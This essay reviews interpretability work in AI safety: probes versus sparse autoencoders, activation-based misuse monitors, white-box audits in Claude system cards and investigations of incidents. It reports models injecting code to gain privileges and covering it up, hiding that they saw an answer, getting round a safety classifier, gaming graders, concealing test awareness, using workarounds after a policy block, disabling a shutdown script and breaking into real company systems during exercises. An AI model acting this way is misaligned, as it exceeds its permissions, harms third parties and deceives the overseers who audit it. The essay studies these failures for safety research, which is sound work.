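In the comments on DeepMind's post, Sam Marks, who led Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, argued that even a perfect SAE might not make a better classifier, so the experiment's result was weak evidence of how well SAEs break down a model's activations. Another reader pointed out that a plain probe detects harmful intent as the researchers define it, while an SAE might find the model's own, slightly different concept. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a useful task in its own right, and that such a large gap in performance suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. A company with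 labelled examples should use a plain probe, but the experiment did not test the case where a company doesn't know what to look for and so has no examples to label.

### Probes in products

Four of the people behind the SAE post later worked on probes for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how they and their colleagues built monitors to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed Google's deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini. The plain linear probe was inadequate because Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a short harmful request barely changes a score averaged over that many. The researchers instead averaged the scores over ten tokens at a time and took the highest result. The table compares the resulting probe with the plain one and with three language models instructed to classify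 the same prompts.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Plain linear probe | 1.1% | 99.1% | 6.2% |

The overall error combines nine tests and counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. According to one sentence in the paper, a probe outperformed all the language models, but in the full results Flash and Pro did slightly better than every probe. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When it passed Flash the prompts on which it was least confident, about 8 per cent of the total, the combined error was lower than either achieved alone, though the margins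 of uncertainty overlap. Google has not published how many attacks the deployed probes catch or how many innocent users they flag.

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a text classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system as a "shadow deployment", scoring real conversations without affecting them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic for refusal.

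The new system used about one-fortieth of the computation needed by a single text classifier that reads every exchange. Only part of this saving came from the probe, since an earlier two-stage system made entirely of text classifiers had already cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The version with the probe cut it by a further factor of eight. The paper compares the 0.05 per cent with 0.38 per cent for Anthropic's previously published system. Its side-by-side comparison shows a smaller improvement over the previous generation, which scored 0.073 per cent, and the two-stage system without a probe did better than the new one, at 0.036 per cent. However, the new system was the hardest to break. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability.

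The experiment also supports the idea that a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the pair missed fewer attacks than either did alone. In this system, the probe replaced a text classifier in the first check and worked alongside one in the second.

Reflection AI, another developer, reports a clearer advantage for probes. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, its probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in agents' transcripts, against 72.7 per cent for a language model reading the text, with both set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless transcripts. Running the probe on an extra chip slowed the model's output by only 0.6 per cent. This probe isn't linear either, since it carries a memory of earlier tokens. It was trained on more than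 a million labelled passages, and the same automated procedure labelled the training and test data, which may have given the probe an advantage over the text monitor. Determined users can sometimes get past both kinds of monitor.

### Whether a working probe is an interpretability success

Marks argues that monitoring with a probe usually doesn't count as interpretability. If a company uses a probe only to sort conversations and never examines the direction the probe has learned, it is just a classifier that takes activations as input. He would count it among the simple methods that interpretability has to outperform. On that view, DeepMind's SAE results were a defeat for interpretability, and the Gemini probes don't offset it.

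The AgentDecept probe is a good example of Marks's point. The deceptive transcripts came from Gemini, but the researchers replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations. The probe was in effect a text classifier and could not have detected anything hidden inside Gemini. The bracket test also supports Marks, since the researchers who built the earlier probes did not know that their "lie detectors" responded so strongly to obedience.

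One reason to count probes as interpretability is their origin. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers used them between about 2016 and 2019 to find out what a network's layers encoded, such as grammatical categories or sentence length. Probes can also use information that the text doesn't contain, as the two identical denials showed. A probe that distinguishes a lie from the truth when the words are the same is detecting something about the model's internal state, even if nobody can say exactly what.

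Much of this disagreement is about which claim a probe should support. The misuse monitors are good evidence that reading activations can make a safety system cheaper and, when combined with a text classifier, more accurate. They don't show that anyone understands how Gemini or Claude works, because an alarm comes with no explanation. The five grades of evidence don't apply to them either, because the grades concern flaws in a model, while these monitors look for harmful requests and the help a model gives in response.

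Deception probes do fit the grades, and most of their successes are at grade 2, on models that researchers had instructed or trained to lie. In a partial exception, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes detected lies that well-known open models told under pressure about politically sensitive topics. The researchers hadn't planted those lies, but they knew where to look for them.

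## Checking the record on audits before release

Since 2025 Anthropic has used interpretability in its audits of new Claude models and published the results in the models' system cards. The cards describe in detail what happened inside models that cheated, hid what they had done or suspected they were being tested. In most cases researchers already knew about the misconduct from transcripts, and Anthropic does not say that any of the findings below changed a decision to release a model.

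### The cards

When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it used steering to suppress evaluation awareness. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes experiments with more tools, including attribution graphs and SAE features, to investigate particular behaviours. Ordinary testing had shown that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at concealing sabotage and sometimes took risky actions without asking. Anthropic judged neither problem serious enough to affect the release.

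Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, contains the most detailed white-box study. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later published system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (one model with two sets of safeguards) in June, Claude Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a forum commentary on the September card, the card's white-box analysis found much the same problems as in other recent models.

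| Finding | White-box tools | What black-box methods showed | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview had features for concealment active during cover-ups | SAE, activations turned into text | Monitoring of transcripts had surfaced cover-ups | Anthropic adjusted training to reduce the misconduct |
| Mythos Preview got round restrictions during training | SAE | A review of transcripts had found similar behaviour | Anthropic fixed some training problems, without saying which |
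| Mythos Preview suspected tests without saying so | Activations turned into text, probes | The model seldom voiced the suspicion | None |
| Mythos 5 considered how a grader would score it | NLA, probes | A monitor reading the chain of thought flagged far fewer cases | None in direct response |
| Opus 5 registered that it was inventing facts or exceeding its instructions | NLA | Behavioural monitors had already flagged the transcripts | Alignment risk rating unchanged |

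In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic called one of these tools an activation oracle, although it learned to describe activations without being trained to answer questions about them. By April the company had renamed it an activation verbaliser, the term it still uses for the half of an NLA that writes descriptions.

### Concealment and manipulation in Mythos Preview

During internal use, early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic measures to finish a task, and in a few cases hid what they had done. One version needed to edit files it lacked permission to edit, so it found a way to inject code into a configuration file that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the exploit to disable itself afterwards, which, according to a comment in the code, would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the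 clean-up commands, and the verbaliser's output for that step included "cleanup to avoid detection".

In another session, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing that it had seen it, and widened its confidence interval so that the result would not look suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active at the time.

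Anthropic concludes that these versions of the model were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where the text left this ambiguous. But the researchers seem to have used the features to explain cover-ups they had already found. Anthropic's automated monitoring had found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, and the researchers then examined the model's internals in two cases. Both transcripts were already incriminating. The model had called its exploit "sneaky" and had written that its confidence interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

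The features did help Anthropic judge whether the model had seen the answer by accident, which the transcripts could not settle. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic thinks the exposure was accidental. This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence, because SAEs miss things. In a training episode described later in the card, the verbaliser's output referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for this and suspected that their SAE was too small to have learned one.

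The claim about awareness is also stronger than some of the examples behind it, because a model can represent an action as risky or forbidden without representing it as deceptive. In one example, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model left the flag out but added a place for the user to insert it when launching the script. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbaliser's output described the workaround as legitimate, in phrases such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic suggests that the features reflected that the model was getting round a check, but not that it considered this wrong. In another case, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, and Anthropic says that neither tool gives clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong.

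Steering showed that the features also affect behaviour, but not consistently in one direction. When researchers weakened a feature for unsafe and risky code in the credentials case, the model stopped searching the memory and attempted the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the same feature also made the search rarer, because the model often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct, while stronger amplification led mostly to refusals. A strong reading can therefore accompany either misconduct or a refusal, so it isn't a simple measure of danger for monitoring.

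The findings about emotion are also mixed. When researchers amplified patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Amplifying patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. But the card's model welfare assessment reports that a pattern for desperation built up as the model repeatedly failed a task, then dropped when it cheated on the test. One result links misconduct to calm and the other to distress. Both may be right, since deleting somebody's files and gaming a test are different behaviours, but together they rule out any simple rule for predicting misconduct from an emotional pattern.

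The researchers also tried to trace how training had changed these behaviours. They found it hard to attribute the changes to particular internal representations, because the effect of a feature often changed during training. In some cases, searching the text of the training data for key phrases or commands was enough to find examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

### Cases that the features did find

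Interpretability came closer to discovering something new when Anthropic used it to monitor Mythos Preview's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each. Researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and measured how strongly each was active in sampled transcripts. They selected transcripts in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Claude then sorted these into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only writing fiction about deception. People reviewed the worst of the rest.

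A feature for strategic manipulation pointed to an episode in which the model searched the file system for the grading criteria and eventually found them. Features for stealthy investigation and security bypass pointed to another, in which the model had tools only for a web browser but used the computer's application finder to run other commands. A third episode involved a feature for guilt and shame. The model had to delete files, but a bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This was arguably sensible, but Anthropic worried that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could make it more willing to break rules elsewhere.

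Nobody planted these flaws, and they occurred in a real model, so they are the best candidates in the cards for grade 3 evidence. Anthropic also says that it sometimes mitigated training problems found this way, which would be grade 4. It is hard to know what a reader of the transcripts would have missed. In all three episodes the actions were visible in the text, and Anthropic was also using Claude to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate them for concerning behaviour. That review flagged attempts to gain extra access in about 0.2 per cent of episodes. Anthropic doesn't report how many problems it found only through the features.

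The release process also included an audit that missed the most serious behaviour. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent on the company's systems, Anthropic held a 24-hour review. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of test, including a behavioural audit with evaluation awareness suppressed. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic found the worst incidents only later, while monitoring the model's use inside the company. The company says the tests included too few of the long working sessions in which such behaviour occurs, and that the behaviour is too rare to show up in a small sample. Suppressing evaluation awareness cannot reveal misbehaviour that occurs only in situations the tests leave out.

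### Measuring unspoken suspicion

The strongest argument for white-box audits is that they can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in NLA descriptions in 16 per cent of tests for destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bug-fixing tasks. The rate was less than 1 per cent in sampled conversations with real users of Claude.ai. Claude hardly ever voiced the suspicion in the tests, so a monitor reading its output would have missed almost all of it.

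The low rate in real use matters as much as the high rates in tests. NLA descriptions contain made-up details, but if the suspicion were made up at random, it should appear about as often in real conversations as in tests. However, real conversations are mostly ordinary requests, while tests often put the model in a dramatic situation, and an NLA might describe any dramatic situation as a test.

How often Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested depends on whether one counts turns, conversations or whole investigations. Anthropic says in its summary that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. In this audit, another AI investigates the model and can restart the conversation, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations. In the detailed results, 71.3 per cent of these conversations showed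 no unspoken awareness, so the 29 per cent figure seems to count conversations. Awareness, whether spoken or not, appeared in 7.6 per cent of turns, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. A majority of investigations showed some awareness, perhaps partly because some of them end with an open discussion of the test.

For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real use of Claude Code inside the company. Seven, or 0.3 per cent, showed unspoken awareness, and none showed it in words. Anthropic warns that the rate might be higher in real situations with more at stake.

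One test cast the model as a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace, where a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation as though the sale were real. The verbaliser's output included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". From the transcript alone, the model would have appeared to refuse on principle. The verbaliser's output raises the possibility that it refused because it recognised a test, but doesn't establish this.

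Given its other evidence, Anthropic considered the 29 per cent rate low enough to be reasonably confident that it understood how the model behaves in extreme situations. The company had not applied the method to earlier models, so it could not say whether the rate was rising. In a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found spoken awareness significantly more often than in earlier models.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three ways of measuring the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers applied probes and an NLA to activations from 300 tokens in each transcript. They also asked the model at the end of each conversation how likely it was that the exchange had been a test. All three measures were higher for tests than for real use, and rose with how suspicious another model rated the scenario. But across the audit they agreed only weakly with each other.

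The methods disagreed most on the tests where accuracy mattered most, which Anthropic had built from real Claude Code sessions to make them realistic. The probes measured about as little test awareness in Mythos 5 during these tests as in real use, while the NLA and the follow-up questions both gave markedly higher readings. Anthropic suggests that each method may capture a different aspect of awareness, or that some of the measurements may be noisy or flawed. Until researchers know which, a percentage from one method is a poor estimate of how often the model recognises a test.

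Even a perfect measurement of whether a model suspects it is being tested would not show whether the test predicts its real behaviour. Some scenarios are suspicious however well they are built, such as one in which an AI finds a note from an earlier copy of itself explaining how to escape its sandbox. The model's behaviour in the test could still be a good guide if it would also suspect a test when this really happened, but might be misleading if it would take the real event at face value. Anthropic says it can't yet distinguish these cases, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

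### Checking whether good behaviour survives

Steering offers a way to find out whether the suspicion affects behaviour. Researchers find a direction, v, by contrasting prompts in which an agent recognises a test with similar prompts in which it doesn't. During the audit they replace the model's activations, h, with:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. If the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, its behaviour should get worse when this direction is weaker. Researchers also repeat the audit with directions unrelated to tests, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Any steering can disturb a model, so the effect is evidence about evaluation awareness only if it is larger than the effect of these controls.

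Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview using three directions: recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. The model voiced less suspicion and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase came from cooperating with users who wanted help with something harmful. Deception rose a little, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

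This is useful evidence that the model's good results did not come entirely from recognising tests. Such evidence would be hard to get from black-box testing, because researchers can make a scenario more realistic but can't change only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. However, the intervention reduces that awareness without necessarily removing it, so the result may understate how much the model's behaviour depends on recognising tests.

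The results on Mythos 5 were less clear. Only the direction for behaving differently when observed significantly reduced spoken suspicion and significantly increased misbehaviour. The direction for monitoring increased misbehaviour without significantly reducing spoken suspicion, and the one for testing had no effect beyond that of the controls. Anthropic also reports that some controls increased misbehaviour about as much as the first direction did, so it is harder to attribute the increase to reduced suspicion rather than to the disturbance caused by steering.

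The successful direction had its largest effects on accepting claims of authorisation that the model could not verify and on bypassing required approvals. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often identified the problem in its chain of thought and went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. If so, a monitor that looks for concerns in the chain of thought could find them and wrongly predict that the model will behave well.

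A direction may also have effects that its label doesn't describe. Aranguri and Bloom, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, found that the direction for testing may also make a model more conversational and friendly. Anthropic confirmed this in some internal experiments and expects some confusion of this kind to be unavoidable.

Steering has remained a way to check the audit and has not solved the problem of evaluation awareness. Opus 5 also showed elevated evaluation awareness, and Anthropic says its main defence was to run tests based on real sessions, using real computer systems and its own code, which is a black-box method.

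### Hidden awareness of grading

A model can also learn to recognise the grader, the system that scores it during training. It may then learn to score well instead of doing the task well, and behave differently once there is no grader. Anthropic studied this on a somewhat different version of Mythos 5. Researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript of a coding task and used an NLA to describe the activations. Claude then judged whether the descriptions referred to a grader, and whether the model was merely aware of one or seemed to be exploiting it.

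Hidden awareness was common in some of the training tasks, particularly those graded by another model that the researchers thought could be fooled. Apparent exploitation occurred almost only in these tasks. Both became more common as training continued. Anthropic charts the rates by type of task and kind of awareness but gives no overall percentage with the charts. Anyone citing a single figure for "hidden awareness of grading" in Fable 5 therefore needs to specify which tasks it covers and whether it includes awareness the model did not act on.

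A monitor reading the chain of thought also detected the increase but flagged far fewer episodes. Probe results matched the NLA's on which tasks and transcripts involved the most awareness. The researchers could not measure awareness with SAEs, and thought the concept might be too complex for SAEs to capture.

They then steered the model away from awareness of graders and looked at three habits in how it presents its work. The steered model flagged minor decisions as judgement calls less often, drew less attention to its own good conduct and declared less often that it had followed the user's instructions. Its scores from the grader also fell. So the awareness was influencing the model, but mainly its style. When the researchers instead edited the tasks to resemble real use, the habits and scores also declined, although awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training tasks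 must also have encouraged these habits.

This is the clearest example in the cards of a white-box method measuring something that was largely hidden in the text. The finding turned out to be fairly harmless, and Anthropic made no changes to training in direct response. Anthropic did not directly test whether learning to exploit graders makes a model more willing to misbehave in general. It proposes steering the model towards grader awareness and checking whether exploitative behaviour increases, but does not report having done so.

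### Explaining transcripts that monitors had flagged

For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training, then gave a Claude-based investigator access to an NLA and asked it to look for differences between the model's stated reasoning and its activations. In one transcript, a user asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base. The model searched once and reported that there were no relevant papers. A probe for instruction violations flagged the transcript. The NLA's descriptions referred to running out of tokens, although a counter in the conversation showed that 2.43 million remained.

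An explanation like this could help developers choose a fix. If they thought the model was lazy, they might train it to be more thorough, but if they suspected it had a false belief about its budget, they might change how it receives that information. They could also check the explanation with an easy black-box test, varying the counter to see whether the model searches for longer.

The audit of Opus 5 relied even more on other methods to find cases. Anthropic ran the investigator on transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The investigator could therefore explain suspicious behaviour but was unlikely to find anything in a model that looked well behaved. The main findings fell into six groups, including hidden references to graders and awareness that an action was destructive.

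One of the groups illustrates how hard NLA descriptions are to interpret. Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a database in active use, and a policy blocked it. In its reasoning, it considered using a workaround or asking the user to delete the rows, then used the workaround. Just before it acted, the NLA's description suggested that the user had approved, although nobody had. If the model had imagined this approval, it was confused rather than defiant, and a developer would want to know that. But NLA descriptions also contain made-up details, so the imagined approval might exist only in the description. Anthropic reports no experiment on this case that would distinguish the two possibilities.

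The same caution applies when notes that Opus 5 wrote for its own later sessions are described as "self-preservation". Anthropic points out that such phrases described the notes from the outside and did not express a wish to survive. It doesn't consider the behaviour concerning in itself.

### How much the risk reports rely on this work

System cards describe individual models, while Anthropic's risk reports assess how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. Interpretability played a limited role in the company's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Researchers had spent several person-weeks on the interpretability work, which Anthropic called exploratory. The company thought this work would probably catch a hidden goal that was active in many situations, but not one that depended on a particular context.

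Because of this limit, audits can't provide assurance against some of the most worrying flaws. A backdoor, by definition, activates only in certain contexts, and a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises might look normal in every transcript that auditors examine. A few weeks of auditing can still reduce the chance of a cruder problem, such as a model that pursues the same hidden goal in most conversations.

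By April, Anthropic was applying white-box methods on a larger scale, but it rated the alignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. The rating was higher because the new model was more capable and the company used it with more autonomy. It stayed the same for Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's discussion of the Opus 5 rating covers training, tests of covert ability and the monitoring of internal use, but does not cite the NLA findings.

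In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low, attributing the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The most important revision of 2026 therefore followed incidents rather than interpretability findings.

White-box evidence may become more important as chains of thought become less dependable. In April Anthropic disclosed that an error could have influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their chains of thought. Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. For a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that can read its reasoning, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a success rate of 22 per cent, or 14 per cent when the monitor reasons before deciding. Both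 are record highs.

### Other developers and outside checks

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have publicly emphasized other methods more. Google's reported use of Gemini's activations is to detect harmful requests. When DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script, they read its chain of thought. OpenAI researchers have published tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's chain of thought, and Anthropic used some of those tests on Mythos 5. Anthropic's system cards therefore appear to be the fullest public record of white-box audits, so it is hard to tell whether its results are typical. Companies that publish less may be doing similar work privately.

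Nearly all the evidence in that record comes from Anthropic's assessments of its own models. The company chose which transcripts, features and examples to print, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the activations. Anthropic also publishes results that reflect badly on it, such as the failure of its 24-hour review. It brings in outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisations METR and Andon Labs, but their reported work on these models mostly concerns behaviour and capabilities.

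The instruments are not independent of the models either. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. Claude models then investigate the transcripts, sort the findings and judge which descriptions count as awareness. People review the most concerning cases, but only after models related to the one being audited have filtered them several times. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* makes a similar objection to the automated behavioural audit, in which one AI questions the model and another scores the result. The commentary cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Opus to cheat on its tasks. That model still passed the company's automated alignment tests, with a slightly better overall score than before.

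## Checking the record on explaining failures after the event

After a failure, investigators know which transcript to open and roughly where to look, so interpretability should be easier to use for diagnosis than for auditing. Interpretability tools have helped explain a small fault in a Claude model and a failure that researchers produced in the laboratory, but they added much less to the investigation of the most serious incidents of 2026.

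### A fault traced to its training data

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In its announcement of NLAs, Anthropic reports that they helped its researchers find the training data that caused this. Any user could see the fault without a white-box tool, but its cause was hard to find among an enormous number of training examples.

This comes close to grade 4 evidence, in which a finding changes a repair. But the announcement describes no repair, and it doesn't compare the NLA with a direct search of the training data for English prompts with foreign-language replies. Simple text searches had traced some of Mythos Preview's misconduct to its training data. Still, the finding is more convincing than most NLA output because, once the NLA had given researchers a lead, they could check the data themselves and didn't need every detail of the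 description to be right.

### Persona features

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow bad task becomes harmful in unrelated areas. GPT-4o, for example, learned to write insecure code and then began giving malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the mechanism by using an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after the bad training. They then tested which of the changed features could steer the original model towards misalignment.

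The researchers called the most powerful feature the "toxic persona" feature. The training documents that activated it most strongly contained quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it responded most to those that try to change the model's representation of the character it is playing. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a character with consistent traits, not a single trait. This would explain why the damage from training on insecure code spreads to other subjects. The training seems to strengthen a villainous character that the model had already learned in earlier training, and that character behaves badly on every subject.

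The researchers could also use the feature to predict whether a retrained model would be misaligned. This is a useful check on the explanation, but a developer could learn the same thing by asking the model a set of varied questions. The feature would serve as a warning only if it became active before such questions revealed a problem.

Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour, and a developer could have tried this without knowing about persona features. Steering is another repair, but it depends on these features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested steering on four open models. By steering single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million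 web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

This is strong evidence about the mechanism, since changing the features changed the behaviour in both directions and in several models. But the researchers had caused the failure themselves and knew which training data had produced it. They explained how a narrow fault becomes a broad one, which is easier than finding out why a commercial model did something nobody expected.

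### Four break-ins during security exercises

Anthropic faced the harder problem in 2026, when it discovered that four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

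| Model | What it did | How it justified this in its reasoning | Interpretability evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and got into a security company's database | The internet was simulated | Weak signs of unspoken doubt and rationalisation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | The internet was a replica | Weak signs of rationalisation |
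| Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company and deleted records | The company was part of the exercise | None |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Got into an outside system after failing to abandon an impossible task | The system was part of the exercise | None |

Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. It identified the first three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth while assembling records for an outside investigation. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

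In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of a simulation. In its full assessment in September, it withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

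### Testing the model's own explanation

Investigators relied mainly on reading the models' actions and chains of thought. They also interrupted copies of the transcripts to ask the models questions. They tested the answers by resampling, or rerunning a model from a chosen point, often after editing the evidence in front of it, to see whether it acted differently. They also applied interpretability tools to the activations. Anthropic trusted the chains of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both are the model's accounts of itself, and trusting such an account had led to the mistake in July.

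Simple comparisons provided evidence against Mythos 5's account. Investigators took each result the model had received from the systems it was using and showed it, without context, to a fresh copy. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but something about its situation had biased its judgement.

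Investigators then used resampling to test whether the belief in a simulation was driving the behaviour. They made the surroundings look more real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, much as before, so the belief can't have been the whole explanation. The belief did matter, though, because when the model was told flatly that the system was on the public internet, it did not take its original route in any run. In 22 per cent of those runs, it looked for a simulated alternative.

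Another test suggested momentum as an explanation. Investigators reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time once it had taken three more turns.

The diagnosis for Opus 4.7 was different. When asked, it usually said that the company was real, but in 75 per cent of answers it also claimed that it was authorised to access the company's system. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made no difference, and the model still engaged with the company's site in about two-thirds of runs. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent of runs, most of which involved only reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. This clear diagnosis came entirely from editing text, and its practical lesson is to tell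 models exactly what they may attack.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. The edited situations are not exact copies of the original, and a model that resumes a transcript partway through may simply continue the misconduct already in it. Language models also graded most of the results, and people could check only some of the grades. But the same grader judges both the edited and unedited versions, so comparisons between them are fairly robust to a grader that is too strict or lenient.

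### What the activations added

Anthropic used NLAs and a tool called the template lens, or T-lens, to look for differences between what the models wrote and what they represented internally. The T-lens takes the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text, then measures how closely the model's current activation resembles it. A strong match for "perhaps" suggests that the model is representing uncertainty even if its text expresses none. The T-lens gives only a score for each word, which can be hard to interpret, but Anthropic treats agreement between the scores and an NLA's description as meaningful evidence that the concept was present in the activations.

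In Mythos 5's transcript, words of uncertainty were elevated at 11.6 per cent of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences. The NLA provided similar, tentative evidence. The model explicitly described its environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, and the surrounding text contained no language that the NLA could have copied.

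Anthropic calls these findings inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly" suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. This seems right, because the T-lens difference is small and some of the NLA's descriptions are ambiguous. In one, the agent had just confirmed that "a real Stripe Checkout page loaded", which might mean only that the payment page worked. Anthropic reports a matched comparison for the T-lens but not for the 19 per cent, so it is hard to know how often an NLA would describe a simulated website as real.

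The investigators also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to their questions. They counted a sign as stable if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five NLA readings. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4 per cent) showed a stable sign. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that would justify continuing, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

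Anthropic tried to rule out this kind of false reading for the internal research model. Investigators asked the model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, it said it would not, then carried on anyway, and 10 of these answers contained stable signals of rationalisation. Answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped contained none. This is the right sort of comparison, but Anthropic doesn't give the size of the second group, which matters a great deal because the signal is so rare. If the group contained only the 15 other answers in which the model said it would not proceed, there would be nearly an even chance of finding no signals even if they were equally common in both groups.

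Apart from these answers and one point in the transcript, the white-box analysis found no evidence that the research model was hiding doubts. When investigators challenged the model, it at least partly admitted its bias every time, and questioning it revealed the bias more clearly than examining its activations did.

The interpretability work still has some use. Resampling can show that a stated belief doesn't control a model's behaviour, but not whether the model privately doubted it, and activations are a reasonable place to look for such doubt. However, nobody has an independent record of what Mythos 5 believed. Researchers could check the wrong-language finding against the training data and test a persona feature by steering, but here they can only ask whether several uncertain methods support the same conclusion. The company also says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it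 means for a model to hold a belief.

### Checks from outside

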